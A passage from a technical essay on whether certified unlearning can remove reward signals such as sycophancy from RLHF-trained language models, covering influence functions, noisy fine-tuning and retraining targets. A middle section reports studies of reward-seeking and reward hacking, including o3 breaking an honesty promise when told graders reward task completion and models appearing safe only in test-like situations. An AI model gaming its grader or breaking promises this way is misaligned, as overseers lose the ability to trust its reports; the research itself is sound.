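Finding and removing only part of the biased data may still be worthwhile, and the same example gives an idea of how much it achieves. With no penalty on large weights, the reward bonus for the habit is the logarithm of the ratio of its wins to its losses, which is log(20,000/10,000) ≈ 0.69. The table shows how the policy changes as the developer removes more of the 10,000 biased comparisons and retrains perfectly each time, assuming that policy training reaches its exact optimum with β = 0.1. One column is for a rare habit, which appears in 0.1% of the reference model's answers, and the other is for a common one, which appears in 30%.

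| Share of biased comparisons removed | Reward bonus | Odds of the habit multiplied by | Rate of a rare habit | Rate of a common habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 1,024 | 51% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 58 | 5.5% | 96.1% |
| 80% | 0.18 | 6.2 | 0.6% | 72.6% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.16% | 41.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 30% |

For a rare habit such as mentioning goblins, finding and removing half of the biased data would look like a success. Users would see about a ninth as many goblins as before, though still about 55 times as many as in the reference model. For a common habit such as agreeing with the user, removing half would change almost nothing, and removing 80% would still leave the model agreeing far too often. The difficulty of tracing biased data is therefore a stronger objection for common habits than for rare ones.

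The certificate is valid in every row, since it covers only the comparisons the developer removed.

### Several causes, each nearly sufficient

The 50% row also describes a developer who removes all the biased data from one source but overlooks a second. Suppose a policy learned to agree with users' false beliefs from 10,000 biased comparisons, 5,000 from thumbs-up ratings and 5,000 from annotators who like a warm tone. The developer traces the problem to the ratings and removes all of them, with ε and δ both zero. The policy still agrees with false beliefs 96.1% of the time, down from 99.8%.

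Removing only the warm-tone comparisons would have given the same result. Removing both brings the rate down to 30%. Either source is nearly enough on its own to sustain the behaviour, so a developer who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. The flattering GPT-4o update may be a case of this kind, since OpenAI's early view was that several changes may each have contributed.

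The effect depends on how strongly training optimises for reward. With β = 1 instead of 0.1, the policy agrees 46% of the time when both sources are present, 39% with one and 30% with neither, so removing one source removes nearly half of the increase. Redundant causes are mainly a problem when optimisation is strong enough for either one alone to bring the behaviour close to its maximum.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for this kind of change. Let p be the rate at which the reference model shows a behaviour on a given prompt. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its answers that show the behaviour, m₀ the average over its other answers, and Z the average over all of them. At the optimum, preference training changes the rate by

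p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

In the example with both sources, p is 0.3, m₁ is 1,024 and m₀ is 1. The formula gives an increase of about 70 percentage points, which matches the table.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never agrees. A model that consistently gives the same answer to a factual question, regardless of what the user believes, will therefore barely change unless the reward gap is enormous. Preference training amplifies an existing tendency, and removing comparisons can at best undo the amplification. The remaining 30% came from earlier training and would remain even if unlearning perfectly removed every comparison.

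Whether the rate of agreement rises or falls depends on the sign of m₁ − m₀. When optimisation is weak, the rate rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When optimisation is strong, a few very high scores can determine the sign. Suppose agreeing and correcting answers have the same average reward, but one agreeing answer in a hundred scores one point above that average. With β = 0.1, m₁ is about 221 and m₀ is 1, and the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 99%. A developer could therefore remove comparisons until the average bonus for agreement was zero and still end up with a flattering policy.

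In tests on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration. As a remedy, they derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level, and apply it during policy training without having to find the responsible data. The penalty controls the behaviour however many sources sustain it, but it requires a way to detect agreement with a false belief, and it does not remove the comparisons' influence on the reward model.

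Training can also make a behaviour more common when no part of the reward favours it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy, a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. The reward depends only on an action's quality, but the experiment makes a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

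In a language model, a reward for helpfulness could make flattery more common because the model's more helpful answers also happen to be more flattering. If every comparison and score were accurate, there would be no faulty signal to remove, and removing the reward for helpfulness would remove the helpfulness too. This is probably the best support for Barez and colleagues' view that targeted removal can't correct values. It also suggests breaking the correlation instead, by giving the model examples of helpful answers that don't flatter.

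### Learning what graders reward

Training on a signal may also teach a model to look for whatever its grader rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that practice with harmless-looking shortcuts can produce a general strategy in which the model treats the evaluator as separate from the task. Researchers use the term "reward-seeker" for a model that acts on its expectations about the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses two examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A game-playing agent that spins its boat in circles for points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it when it decides not to fake its test results because a grader might notice.

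The second model behaves well, so its answers alone don't reveal whether it seeks reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. They measure reward-seeking by how much more often the model uses a style when the documents describe it as the grader's preference.

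The method needs two opposed preferences because models infer what one authority wants from what they learn about another. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and adopted it, reasoning that the leadership would want to follow the law. The researchers also trained three test models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. With opposed preferences, the method identified the right authority for each model.

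Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised to be honest and is then given a coding task that it will fail if it keeps the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
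|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader also rose over the run, while choices between other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment on the open model gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about such features of a test situation increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models.

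This matters for removal because the documents changed the model's behaviour without rewarding anything. Suppose a developer removes every comparison that favoured flattery, but training on other signals has taught the policy to seek reward. The policy might still flatter users if its training data also included the common research finding that human raters like agreeable answers. This extrapolates from experiments on coding tasks, but the mechanism is the same.

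Further training may not help either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward receives the same reward as a model that shares the developer's aims, so training does not penalise it. Since every accurately predicted reward reinforces the strategy, removing any single reward signal would leave most of that reinforcement in place.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. A separate analysis, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To illustrate why, suppose training has ten rounds, and each round multiplies the odds of any strategy that earns reward in that round's environment by e (about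 2.7). If every round uses the same environment, a narrow habit and a general strategy both grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If each round uses a different environment, the narrow habit earns reward in only one and grows by a factor of 2.7, while the general strategy still grows by 22,000. Even if the general strategy started a thousand times rarer than the habit, it would end up about eight times as common.

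In the *Physics of RL* model too, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training, but did not find the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another replication problem. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute trained Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models in environments where the models could cheat. The models consistently learned to cheat, but broader misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform for reward-seeking to be useful, which would fit the prediction about variety, but the o3 effect may also be specific to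 certain models.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes behaviours harder to change afterwards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* taught models shortcuts in four controlled environments, such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. Some of the shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that good behaviour persisted in a similar way. After harmful fine-tuning, a model trained with rewards for beneficial traits lost 0.26 points less of its alignment score, averaged across three broad tests, than a version from before that training. The comparison had no control that received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the amount of training may have mattered more than its content.

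### When one signal is the main cause

Defenders of data removal can accept much of this, since a certificate does not guarantee the removal of behaviour that other data would have produced anyway. But when one signal is the main cause of a behaviour, removing that signal's influence also removes most of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues' distinction is consistent with this, because a reward that the developer stores and applies separately is easy to identify, even if the comparisons behind it are not.

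Some preferences also seem more separate than others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to have a particular character, including a preference about cheese and a preference for America, and then put them through further reinforcement learning. In a control condition with harmless prompts and no reward opposing either preference, the cheese preference stayed at 90% to 99.7%, while the preference for America ended between 19% and 89%. Ordinary training on coding tasks left the preference for America at 60% or 77%, depending on how the character training had presented the rules.

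One possible reason is that a preference for a country conflicts with other things a model has learned, such as impartiality, while almost nothing else depends on its taste in cheese. If so, the sceptics are right about preferences that are closely connected to a model's other values, but a verbal tic is more like the taste in cheese. However, the result is only indirect evidence about what a developer could remove on purpose, because it concerns what later training wears away.

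An experiment could settle much of the dispute without using any unlearning method. Perfect removal of a signal gives the same result as training without it, so researchers could simply train without it and measure what remains. They might take a policy trained on five reward signals, then repeat the training with each signal left out in turn and with each pair left out. That makes 16 versions, including the original, or 48 training runs with three random seeds each. For each behaviour, they would compute

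(rate with all signals − rate without this signal) / (rate with all signals − rate before reinforcement learning).

A value near 1 would mean that the signal was the main cause and that certified removal of it would also fix the behaviour. In the example with two sources of flattery, the value is about 0.05 for each source alone and 1 for the pair, so the design has to include pairs. Even then, the design would miss a behaviour with three sufficient causes.

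Højmark and colleagues' test could then measure reward-seeking in each version. If a model trained without the flattery signal follows its grader as closely as the original does, the developer should expect flattery to return whenever the model has reason to think graders like flattery. The training would have to be about as long and varied as a commercial model's, because *Physics of RL* predicts the least reward-seeking in small experiments with one narrow task.

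## Whether the guarantees hold for deep networks

Retraining, rollback and sharding remove data exactly from a network of any depth, because they don't rely on an estimate of the weights that retraining would have produced. The certified methods that need less computation do rely on such an estimate, and Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee only for linear models with a convex loss. A policy is a deep network, often with billions of weights. Since 2024, several groups have proved guarantees for deep networks, but the proofs require so much added noise that the model may lose most of what it learned.

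### Why the convex proof fails

A network with only two weights already has two of the three problems. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input itself. For an input of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, including at a = b = 1 and at a = 2, b = 0.5. The final weights after retraining depend on the starting weights, so a removal method has no single correct set of weights to aim for.

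The Newton update divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, so it needs positive curvature in every direction. At a = b = 1, the curvature is 4 in the direction that raises both weights together and zero along the curve, so the division is impossible. At a = b = 0, the curvature is 2 in one direction and −2 in another, and dividing by a negative number can move the weights in a direction that increases the loss.

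Real networks have the same problem in many more directions. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that trained networks have many directions with zero or almost zero curvature. In a small image network, they saw the number grow during training. A developer can skip the exactly flat directions, but the nearly flat ones are worse. If the gradient is 0.01 in a direction with curvature 0.0001, the update moves the weights by 100, which would wreck most networks.

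The third problem is that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. In the convex proof, the full gradient is zero, so the gradient of the remaining loss comes entirely from the removed comparison. If training stopped early, the full gradient isn't zero, and a Newton step mixes removal with further training.

To fix this, Bui and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the cube of the distance moved, which restrains large updates more than small ones. A later ICLR 2026 conference paper, *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, finds that flat directions also degrade Newton unlearning in large language models. It offers a version of the cubic penalty that can run on these models and performs about as well as the best uncertified methods. But Bui and colleagues explicitly aim for weights close to the retrained ones instead of the (ε, δ) guarantee, so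 their penalty makes the update usable but does not certify it.

### How reliable influence estimates are

Influence functions use the same formula to estimate which training examples were responsible for an output, so they have the same weaknesses. They can still help find a forget set if their rankings are roughly right.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence estimates on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separated out the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, to confirm that the model had learned the property from them, and then checked whether influence estimates ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property,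 and the results varied with the property, the model size and the approximation used.

Sindlinger and colleagues review two earlier results that matter for tracing a preference. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Another group found that the usual score, based on the loss for a whole answer, tends to pick out examples related to the answer's general concepts rather than the trait of interest. For an answer that explains fractions with goblins, it could pick out examples about fractions. A score based on the trait did better, which gives some support for ranking comparisons by their effect on the goblin bonus alone.

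Influence functions may also misjudge the effect of removing groups of examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used them on a 67-million-parameter model and checked the method by training 270 models with different groups of data removed. It warns that the estimates may miss redundancy, where only removing a whole group has a measurable effect. Two sources of flattery would be redundant in this way if each were nearly enough to teach the preference. The paper also notes that in deep networks, influence functions approximate roughly what would happen if the model adjusted to the removal while staying close to its old weights and predictions, rather than the result of retraining. That is reasonable for a search tool, but a certificate needs a proven bound on the distance to the retrained model.

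### Adding damping

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, made an early attempt at such a bound. They add a damping term λ to the curvature in every direction before dividing, so that flat and negative directions become positive:

w̃ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the retain set. They also restrict training to weights of total length at most C. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most M, and κ is its smallest curvature, they prove that the distance from w̃ to the retrained weights is at most

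2C(MC + λ)/(λ + κ).

The developer then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this distance. The version they use in practice has more terms because they also estimate the Hessian from samples.

If κ is zero or negative, as is normal in a deep network, the bound is no better than the guarantee the developer would have without the update. The fraction (MC + λ)/(λ + κ) is then at least 1, so the bound is at least 2C, which is already the greatest possible distance between any two sets of weights of length at most C.

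Measurements on a small image network support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, removed some of the data, and compared the bound with the actual distance to a retrained model.

| Damping λ | Proven bound on the distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.2 |
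| 1,000 | 47 | 26.2 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.2 |

More damping greatly improves the bound but barely changes the actual distance from the retrained model. At the heaviest setting the update hardly moves the weights, so the distance there, 26.2, must be close to the distance between the original and retrained models. No lighter setting brought the weights any nearer. The network's accuracy on the removed photographs fits this explanation, since it fell only from 88.0% to 87.8% after removal, while the retrained network scored 82.7%.

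The quantities in the bound are also hard to know. M has to hold for every set of weights training might reach. Zhang and colleagues set it by hand, as earlier work had done, and acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise. Even with M set by hand, their guarantees are loose. One of their tests on handwritten digits uses ε = 1,000, so e^ε has 435 digits and the certificate rules out almost nothing. They also tested ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy was 92.9% after unlearning, compared with 93.3% after retraining, and across their tests the method was more than ten times faster than retraining. This was useful early work, but accuracy probably stayed high because the method changed the network so little.

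### Noisy fine-tuning

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires no assumptions about the loss. It uses noise to erase the difference between two possible starting points, the original model and one trained without the forget set, and does not calculate where retraining would have ended.

The developer first scales the weights down if their total length exceeds a radius C₀. Then come T steps of training on the retain set:

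x_(t+1) = x_t − η(clip(g_t) + λx_t) + noise.

η is the step size, and λ now sets the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Clipping shortens the gradient g_t to length C₁ if it is longer, and the noise added to each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Afterwards the developer can train normally on the retain set, without noise, because post-processing can't weaken the guarantee.

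Clipping replaces the assumptions about curvature. Imagine running the procedure twice, once from each starting point. After the first clip, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. On a jagged loss, their gradients could point in opposite directions, but each clipped gradient has length at most C₁, so one step can push the models apart by at most 2ηC₁. The noise therefore only has to hide a known distance, whatever the shape of the loss. Without weight decay, Koloskova and colleagues prove that this requires

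σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)²/(ε²T).

With more steps, the noise is divided into smaller amounts, but the models can also drift further apart. The noise per step is lowest at T = C₀/(ηC₁).

Weight decay reduces the noise further, because it shrinks the initial difference at every step:

σ² = 72ηλ log(1/δ) · (C₀(1 − ηλ)^T + C₁/λ)²/ε².

However, this formula holds only if ηλ is between 1/2 and 1. Each step then multiplies the old weights by less than 1/2, so after ten steps they are less than a thousandth of their original size. Ordinary weight decay shrinks weights by a small fraction of a percent per step.

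The certificate also differs from Guo and colleagues' original definition because it compares the unlearned model with one that was retrained without the forget set and then put through the same clipping and noise. It therefore stays valid even if the clipping and noise ruin both models.

The main tests removed the influence of a random 10% of the data, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, from two networks. One had about 4,000 weights and classified handwritten digits, and the other had 20,000 and classified CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the number of passes over the data needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. "One-shot noise" means clipping the original weights, adding all the noise at once, and then training normally.

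| Accuracy | Retraining | One-shot noise | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning is faster in every row, and Koloskova and colleagues conclude that it preserves some useful information from the original model. The settings they report for one CIFAR-10 run make this doubtful. With η = 0.01 and λ = 50, each of the 30 noisy steps halved the weights, so the original weights shrank to about a billionth of their size. The clipped gradients contributed a vector of length at most C₁/λ = 0.2, while the noise, at σ = 0.25 in each of 20,000 weights, added up to a vector of length about 41. By the end of those steps the network was nearly all noise, and its accuracy had fallen almost to zero. The later training may have been faster only because this noise was a better starting point than the one used for retraining.

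*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general argument for the same conclusion. The guarantee covers any two starting points within the clipping radius, and one of these can be a randomly initialised network. So if noisy fine-tuning reliably produces a good model from the original weights in a certain number of steps, it must do so almost as reliably from random weights in the same number of steps, which is a form of retraining. Under this kind of certificate, unlearning therefore can't both guarantee good accuracy and be much faster than the fastest possible retraining.

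Noisy fine-tuning works better when most of the network never depended on the forget set. In another experiment, Koloskova and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on public photographs, replaced its last layer with a small three-layer network, and froze the rest. They certified the removal of data from the new layers at ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, 10% faster than retraining. On a 100-class version of the task, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy never got above 20% on that task, even with a far weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

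This arrangement matches a reward model with a small non-linear network on top of frozen features, so a certificate for that design is feasible. Unlearning would save a developer little computation, though, because retraining such a small network takes almost as few passes as unlearning does.

### How the noise grows with the model

The formula for one-shot noise shows why large models are so much harder. The required standard deviation in each weight is

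σ = C₀ · √(8 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

which at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 is about 9.7 times the clipping radius. Suppose the developer sets C₀ to the full length of the weight vector, so that clipping changes nothing. In a model with d weights, a typical weight then has size C₀/√d. Every weight receives noise of 9.7C₀, which is 9.7√d times its own size.

| Number of weights | Noise as a multiple of a typical weight |
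|---|---|
| 4,000 | 610 |
| 20,000 | 1,400 |
| 11 million | 32,000 |
| 8 billion | 870,000 |

A smaller clipping radius does not help, because it shrinks the weights as much as the noise. Even the smallest network in the table loses almost everything it has learned. It can relearn a simple task in a few passes over the data, but a language model with 8 billion weights would have to repeat its pretraining.

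Koloskova and colleagues' second variant clips the whole set of weights after every step instead of clipping the gradient. With about 12 steps, this lowers the noise per step from 9.7 times the radius to between 1 and 2 times the radius. For a model with 8 billion weights and a radius equal to the length of the full weight vector, the noise is still more than 100,000 times the size of a typical weight.

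Model size is much less of a problem in the convex case. The expected error of Doikov and Koloskova's method also grows with √d, but extra Newton steps can offset this, and the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of d. A deep network has no single minimum for the steps to approach, so extra steps can't offset the error in this way.

### Hiding only the change since a clean checkpoint

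A developer who has a checkpoint from before the forget set was used only needs to hide how the weights have changed since then, because the checkpoint does not depend on that data. The developer can clip this change to a radius R, add it back to the checkpoint, and add noise of 9.7R to every weight. The reference model is trained from the same checkpoint without the forget set, with the same clipping and noise applied.

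Reinforcement learning might change the weights by a vector only 0.1% as long as the weight vector. For 8 billion weights, the noise then falls from 870,000 times a typical weight to 870 times, which is still far too much. To reduce the noise to 1% of a typical weight, the developer would have to clip the change to one part in 87 million of the weight vector's length, which would leave only one part in 87,000 of the original change.

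At R = 0, the method adds no noise and returns the checkpoint, so it is a rollback. Small values of R are hardly better. Even in the direction of the change made by later training, the noise is 9.7 times as large as what remains of that change after clipping, so the developer adds noise to the model and keeps almost none of the later training.

However, the clipping radius overstates how much the noise has to hide, because most of the change since the checkpoint would have happened without the forget set as well. The noise only has to hide the distance between the model trained with the forget set and the one trained without it. If a developer could prove that this distance was small, the noise could be small too. For one-shot noise at 1% of a typical weight, the distance between the two 8-billion-weight models would have to be at most about one part in 43 million of the length of their weight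 vectors. That is far smaller than the rounding error from storing the weights in 16 bits.

### Spreading the noise over blocks

Dolgova and Stich use this distance in place of the clipping radius, and they also change how the noise enters the model. They start from a case where plain noisy fine-tuning failed. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, from 88% to below 20%, and the model did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary training.

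They trace this to a minimum noise level in Koloskova and colleagues' analysis, which applies to each step however many steps the developer takes. The noise is added to every weight, so its total length grows with √d, where d is the number of weights, while clipping caps the length of the gradient. In a network with millions of weights, the noise overwhelms the training signal from the retain set. The minimum comes from this method of proof, and Dolgova and Stich note that a better analysis might allow less noise.

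Dolgova and Stich's own method divides the weight space into k orthogonal blocks. The developer runs noisy fine-tuning on one block while keeping the others fixed, then moves to the next. Once every block has received noise, a final round of ordinary training follows. The noise per weight is the same as before, but with ten blocks the noise vector at each step is about a third as long, so each step does less damage. Because the privacy losses of the blocks add up, each block gets a share of the total, and Dolgova and Stich prove that the whole procedure keeps the same ε and δ.

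They tested it with δ = 0.00001 and several values of ε, on a 4.4-million-weight network for handwritten digits and on ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell less than with plain noisy fine-tuning and recovered better, even when both methods used the smaller distance. In one CIFAR-10 test, which removed a class of photographs, the new method took 0.85 minutes and scored 83.4% on test images, while retraining took 46 minutes and scored 86.1%.

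The weak point is the developer's estimate of the distance. Dolgova and Stich estimate it by training ten pairs of models, with the same random seeds and data order, where one model in each pair is trained on the data to be removed and the other on replacements. They take a high value from the ten measured distances, and the certificate holds only if the true distance is no larger than that value. Ten pairs are too few to show that a larger distance is rare. By the same 3/n rule as for behavioural tests, the developer would need about 300,000 pairs to support a failure rate of 0.00001, matching δ.

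Calibration also takes far longer than the unlearning. At 46 minutes each, 20 training runs take about 15 hours. A company could reuse the resulting estimate for many similar deletion requests, but a developer removing one preference would have to train models without the preference data to get the estimate. Each of those models already solves the problem exactly, so the developer would have no reason to unlearn the original.

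### Forget sets that have something in common

Most of these tests removed a random sample, which leaves a smaller dataset with roughly the same distribution. Removing a preference is different because the developer selects the comparisons that express it. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) examine how such non-random removal affects Newton methods.

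Removing similar examples changes the balance of the remaining data, so the retrained weights can be far from the original ones. This increases the noise for two reasons. The Newton update approximates the loss with a quadratic around the original weights, which becomes less accurate with distance, and the bound must allow for the steepest changes anywhere between the original and retrained weights.

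Guo and Cao use a trust-region method, which replaces the single long step with several short ones. After each step, they compare the actual fall in the loss with the fall the quadratic curve predicted. They accept the step if the two agree well enough, and otherwise go back and try a shorter one. They compared this method with Zhang and colleagues' damped update on forget sets chosen to shift the data by about the same amount.

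| Task and method | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after unlearning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, damped Newton | 96.8% | 92.6% | 4.2 points |
| Digits, trust region | 96.0% | 94.7% | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, damped Newton | 78.4% | 69.2% | 9.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, trust region | 76.8% | 73.6% | 3.2 points |

The gap is about three times smaller with short steps. The retrained models also differ in accuracy, which Guo and Cao acknowledge may account for part of the difference. But the unlearned models are better in absolute terms too, and their advantage held as the shift increased.

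The proof is less convincing than the experiment. It assumes that, after damping, the curvature is positive throughout the region the method explores, and it treats the retrained model as the minimum of that damped loss. In effect, it assumes the loss is convex wherever it matters. The method handles a concentrated forget set better, but it doesn't solve the problem of many minima.

Noisy fine-tuning has an advantage here. The noise formulas in Koloskova and colleagues' work don't depend on the size or contents of the forget set, so the same noise covers one comparison or ten thousand that all favour goblins. The guarantee is this general because the noise is enough to hide any difference. Dolgova and Stich give up this generality by using an estimated distance, and they advise estimating it again if the kind of removal changes substantially.

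### The largest certified models

Certificates for deep networks remain rare. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 works on keeping data out of models. Of the unlearning papers they counted, 98 offered no certificate, 14 had one for convex losses, and 11 had one for non-convex losses. Most methods for large language models had no certificate. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a practical reason. Methods for language models mostly use the gradients of the forget set, perhaps with a modest sample of other text, while certified methods typically need more, such as special preparation during the original training.

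No published (ε, δ) certificate appears to cover the removal of training data from a whole large language model. The largest networks certified across all their weights seem to be image classifiers such as ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny. Their guarantees already depend on constants set by hand or distances estimated from a few training runs, and an 8-billion-weight language model is about 700 times the size of ResNet-18.

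Larger generative models have a different kind of certificate. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds how often an image generator still produces a concept that a developer tried to remove. The method samples outputs, counts failures with automatic classifiers, and adds margins for sampling error and classifier mistakes. Its theorem also uses ε and δ, but for the total margin of error and the chance that the bound is wrong. The sampling margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 15,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. Like other behavioural certificates, this one can cover a model of any size but doesn't limit what the removed data left in the weights.

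## Whether a model without the signal is well defined

Every (ε, δ) certificate compares the edited model with a model trained without something. In a deletion request, that something is clearly one person's records. It is less clear for a reward preference, because "trained without the signal" can describe several different training runs, which lead to different policies. A developer who offers a certificate has to specify which run it refers to, and this is difficult when the policy generated part of its own training data.

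### Deleting, switching off or relabelling

Suppose a reward model for style has learned two bonuses from comparisons. Playful answers get a bonus of log 3, because annotators preferred them to plain ones three times out of four. A playful answer that mentions a goblin gets a further bonus of log 2. This second bonus comes from 30,000 comparisons like those in the earlier example, of which 20,000 came from indifferent annotators who split evenly and 10,000 from a biased source that always chose the goblin.

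Out of 1,000 answers, the reference model writes 800 plain ones, 190 playful ones without goblins and 10 playful ones with goblins. All other rewards are the same for these three kinds of answer. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a playful answer by 9, and by another 4 if it includes a goblin.

The developer could delete the 10,000 biased comparisons, set the weight of the whole style reward to zero, or keep the biased comparisons and correct their labels so that the goblin answer loses.

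| What the developer does before retraining | Plain | Playful, no goblin | Playful, with goblin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.9% | 59.6% | 12.5% |
| Deletes the biased comparisons | 30.8% | 65.8% | 3.5% |
| Sets the style reward's weight to zero | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Relabels the biased comparisons | 31.6% | 67.5% | 0.9% |

Deletion removes the goblin bonus completely, but goblins remain 3.5 times as common as in the reference model because the policy now writes many more playful answers, and 5% of those mention a goblin, as before. Switching off the style reward restores the old rate but loses the playfulness. Relabelling keeps the playfulness and trains the policy to mildly avoid goblins, so only 1.3% of its playful answers mention one. But if the developer relabelled the biased comparisons with an even split, as indifferent annotators would have, the result would be the same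 as deletion.

Guo and colleagues' definition of certified removal covers only deletion. A developer could use the same inequalities to compare the edited model with one trained under a different reward or different labels, but would have to write that comparison into the definition.

Even after setting the unwanted signal's weight to zero, the developer must decide whether to rescale the remaining weights. If the total reward was 0.8 times helpfulness plus 0.2 times style, the developer could remove style and either leave the helpfulness weight at 0.8 or raise it to 1. With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in helpfulness multiplies an answer's odds by 5.0 at a weight of 0.8 and by 7.4 at a weight of 1.

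### When the old model already fits the retained data

The dataset doesn't always determine the model. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies models with enough weights to fit every training example perfectly. Many settings of the weights then fit the retain set equally well, including the original model's.

Suppose a model has two weights. The retained example has zero loss exactly when the first weight is 1, and the example to be removed has zero loss exactly when the second is 5. Training on both gives (1, 5). These weights also minimise the loss on the retained example alone, so the original model fits the description "a model that minimises the loss on the retain set", although its second weight came entirely from the removed example. The gradients on both examples are also zero at these weights. Block and colleagues prove that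 in this situation, an update built from loss gradients at the original weights only adds whatever noise the method includes.

They propose a tie-breaking rule that sets the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data, for instance the one with the smallest weights. In the example, that model is (1, 0). The target is sensible but stipulated, since ordinary training is not guaranteed to end at the simplest solution. A deep policy needs a rule of this kind, but the linear reward model does not, because its loss has a single minimum.

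### The order of training

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, by Jiatong Yu and colleagues (October 2025), makes the strongest argument against a single target. Language models are trained in several stages, and changing the order of the stages produces a different model. Yu and colleagues consider what happens when a developer applies the same unlearning method to two models trained on the same stages in different orders.

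Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Each stage fits a dataset (X, y) while holding the weights θ near their previous values, by minimising

‖Xθ − y‖² + λ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. With probability one, they end with different weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples, with features X_U, by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the squared error on those examples.

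Let Δ_t be the difference between the two models' weights after t steps. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the target values, which leaves

Δ_t = (I + M)Δ_(t−1), where M = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U

and η is the step size. In any direction that the forget examples don't use, M is zero and the gap stays as it was. In the directions they do use, M is positive, so every step stretches the gap by a constant factor greater than 1. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on m test points is at least

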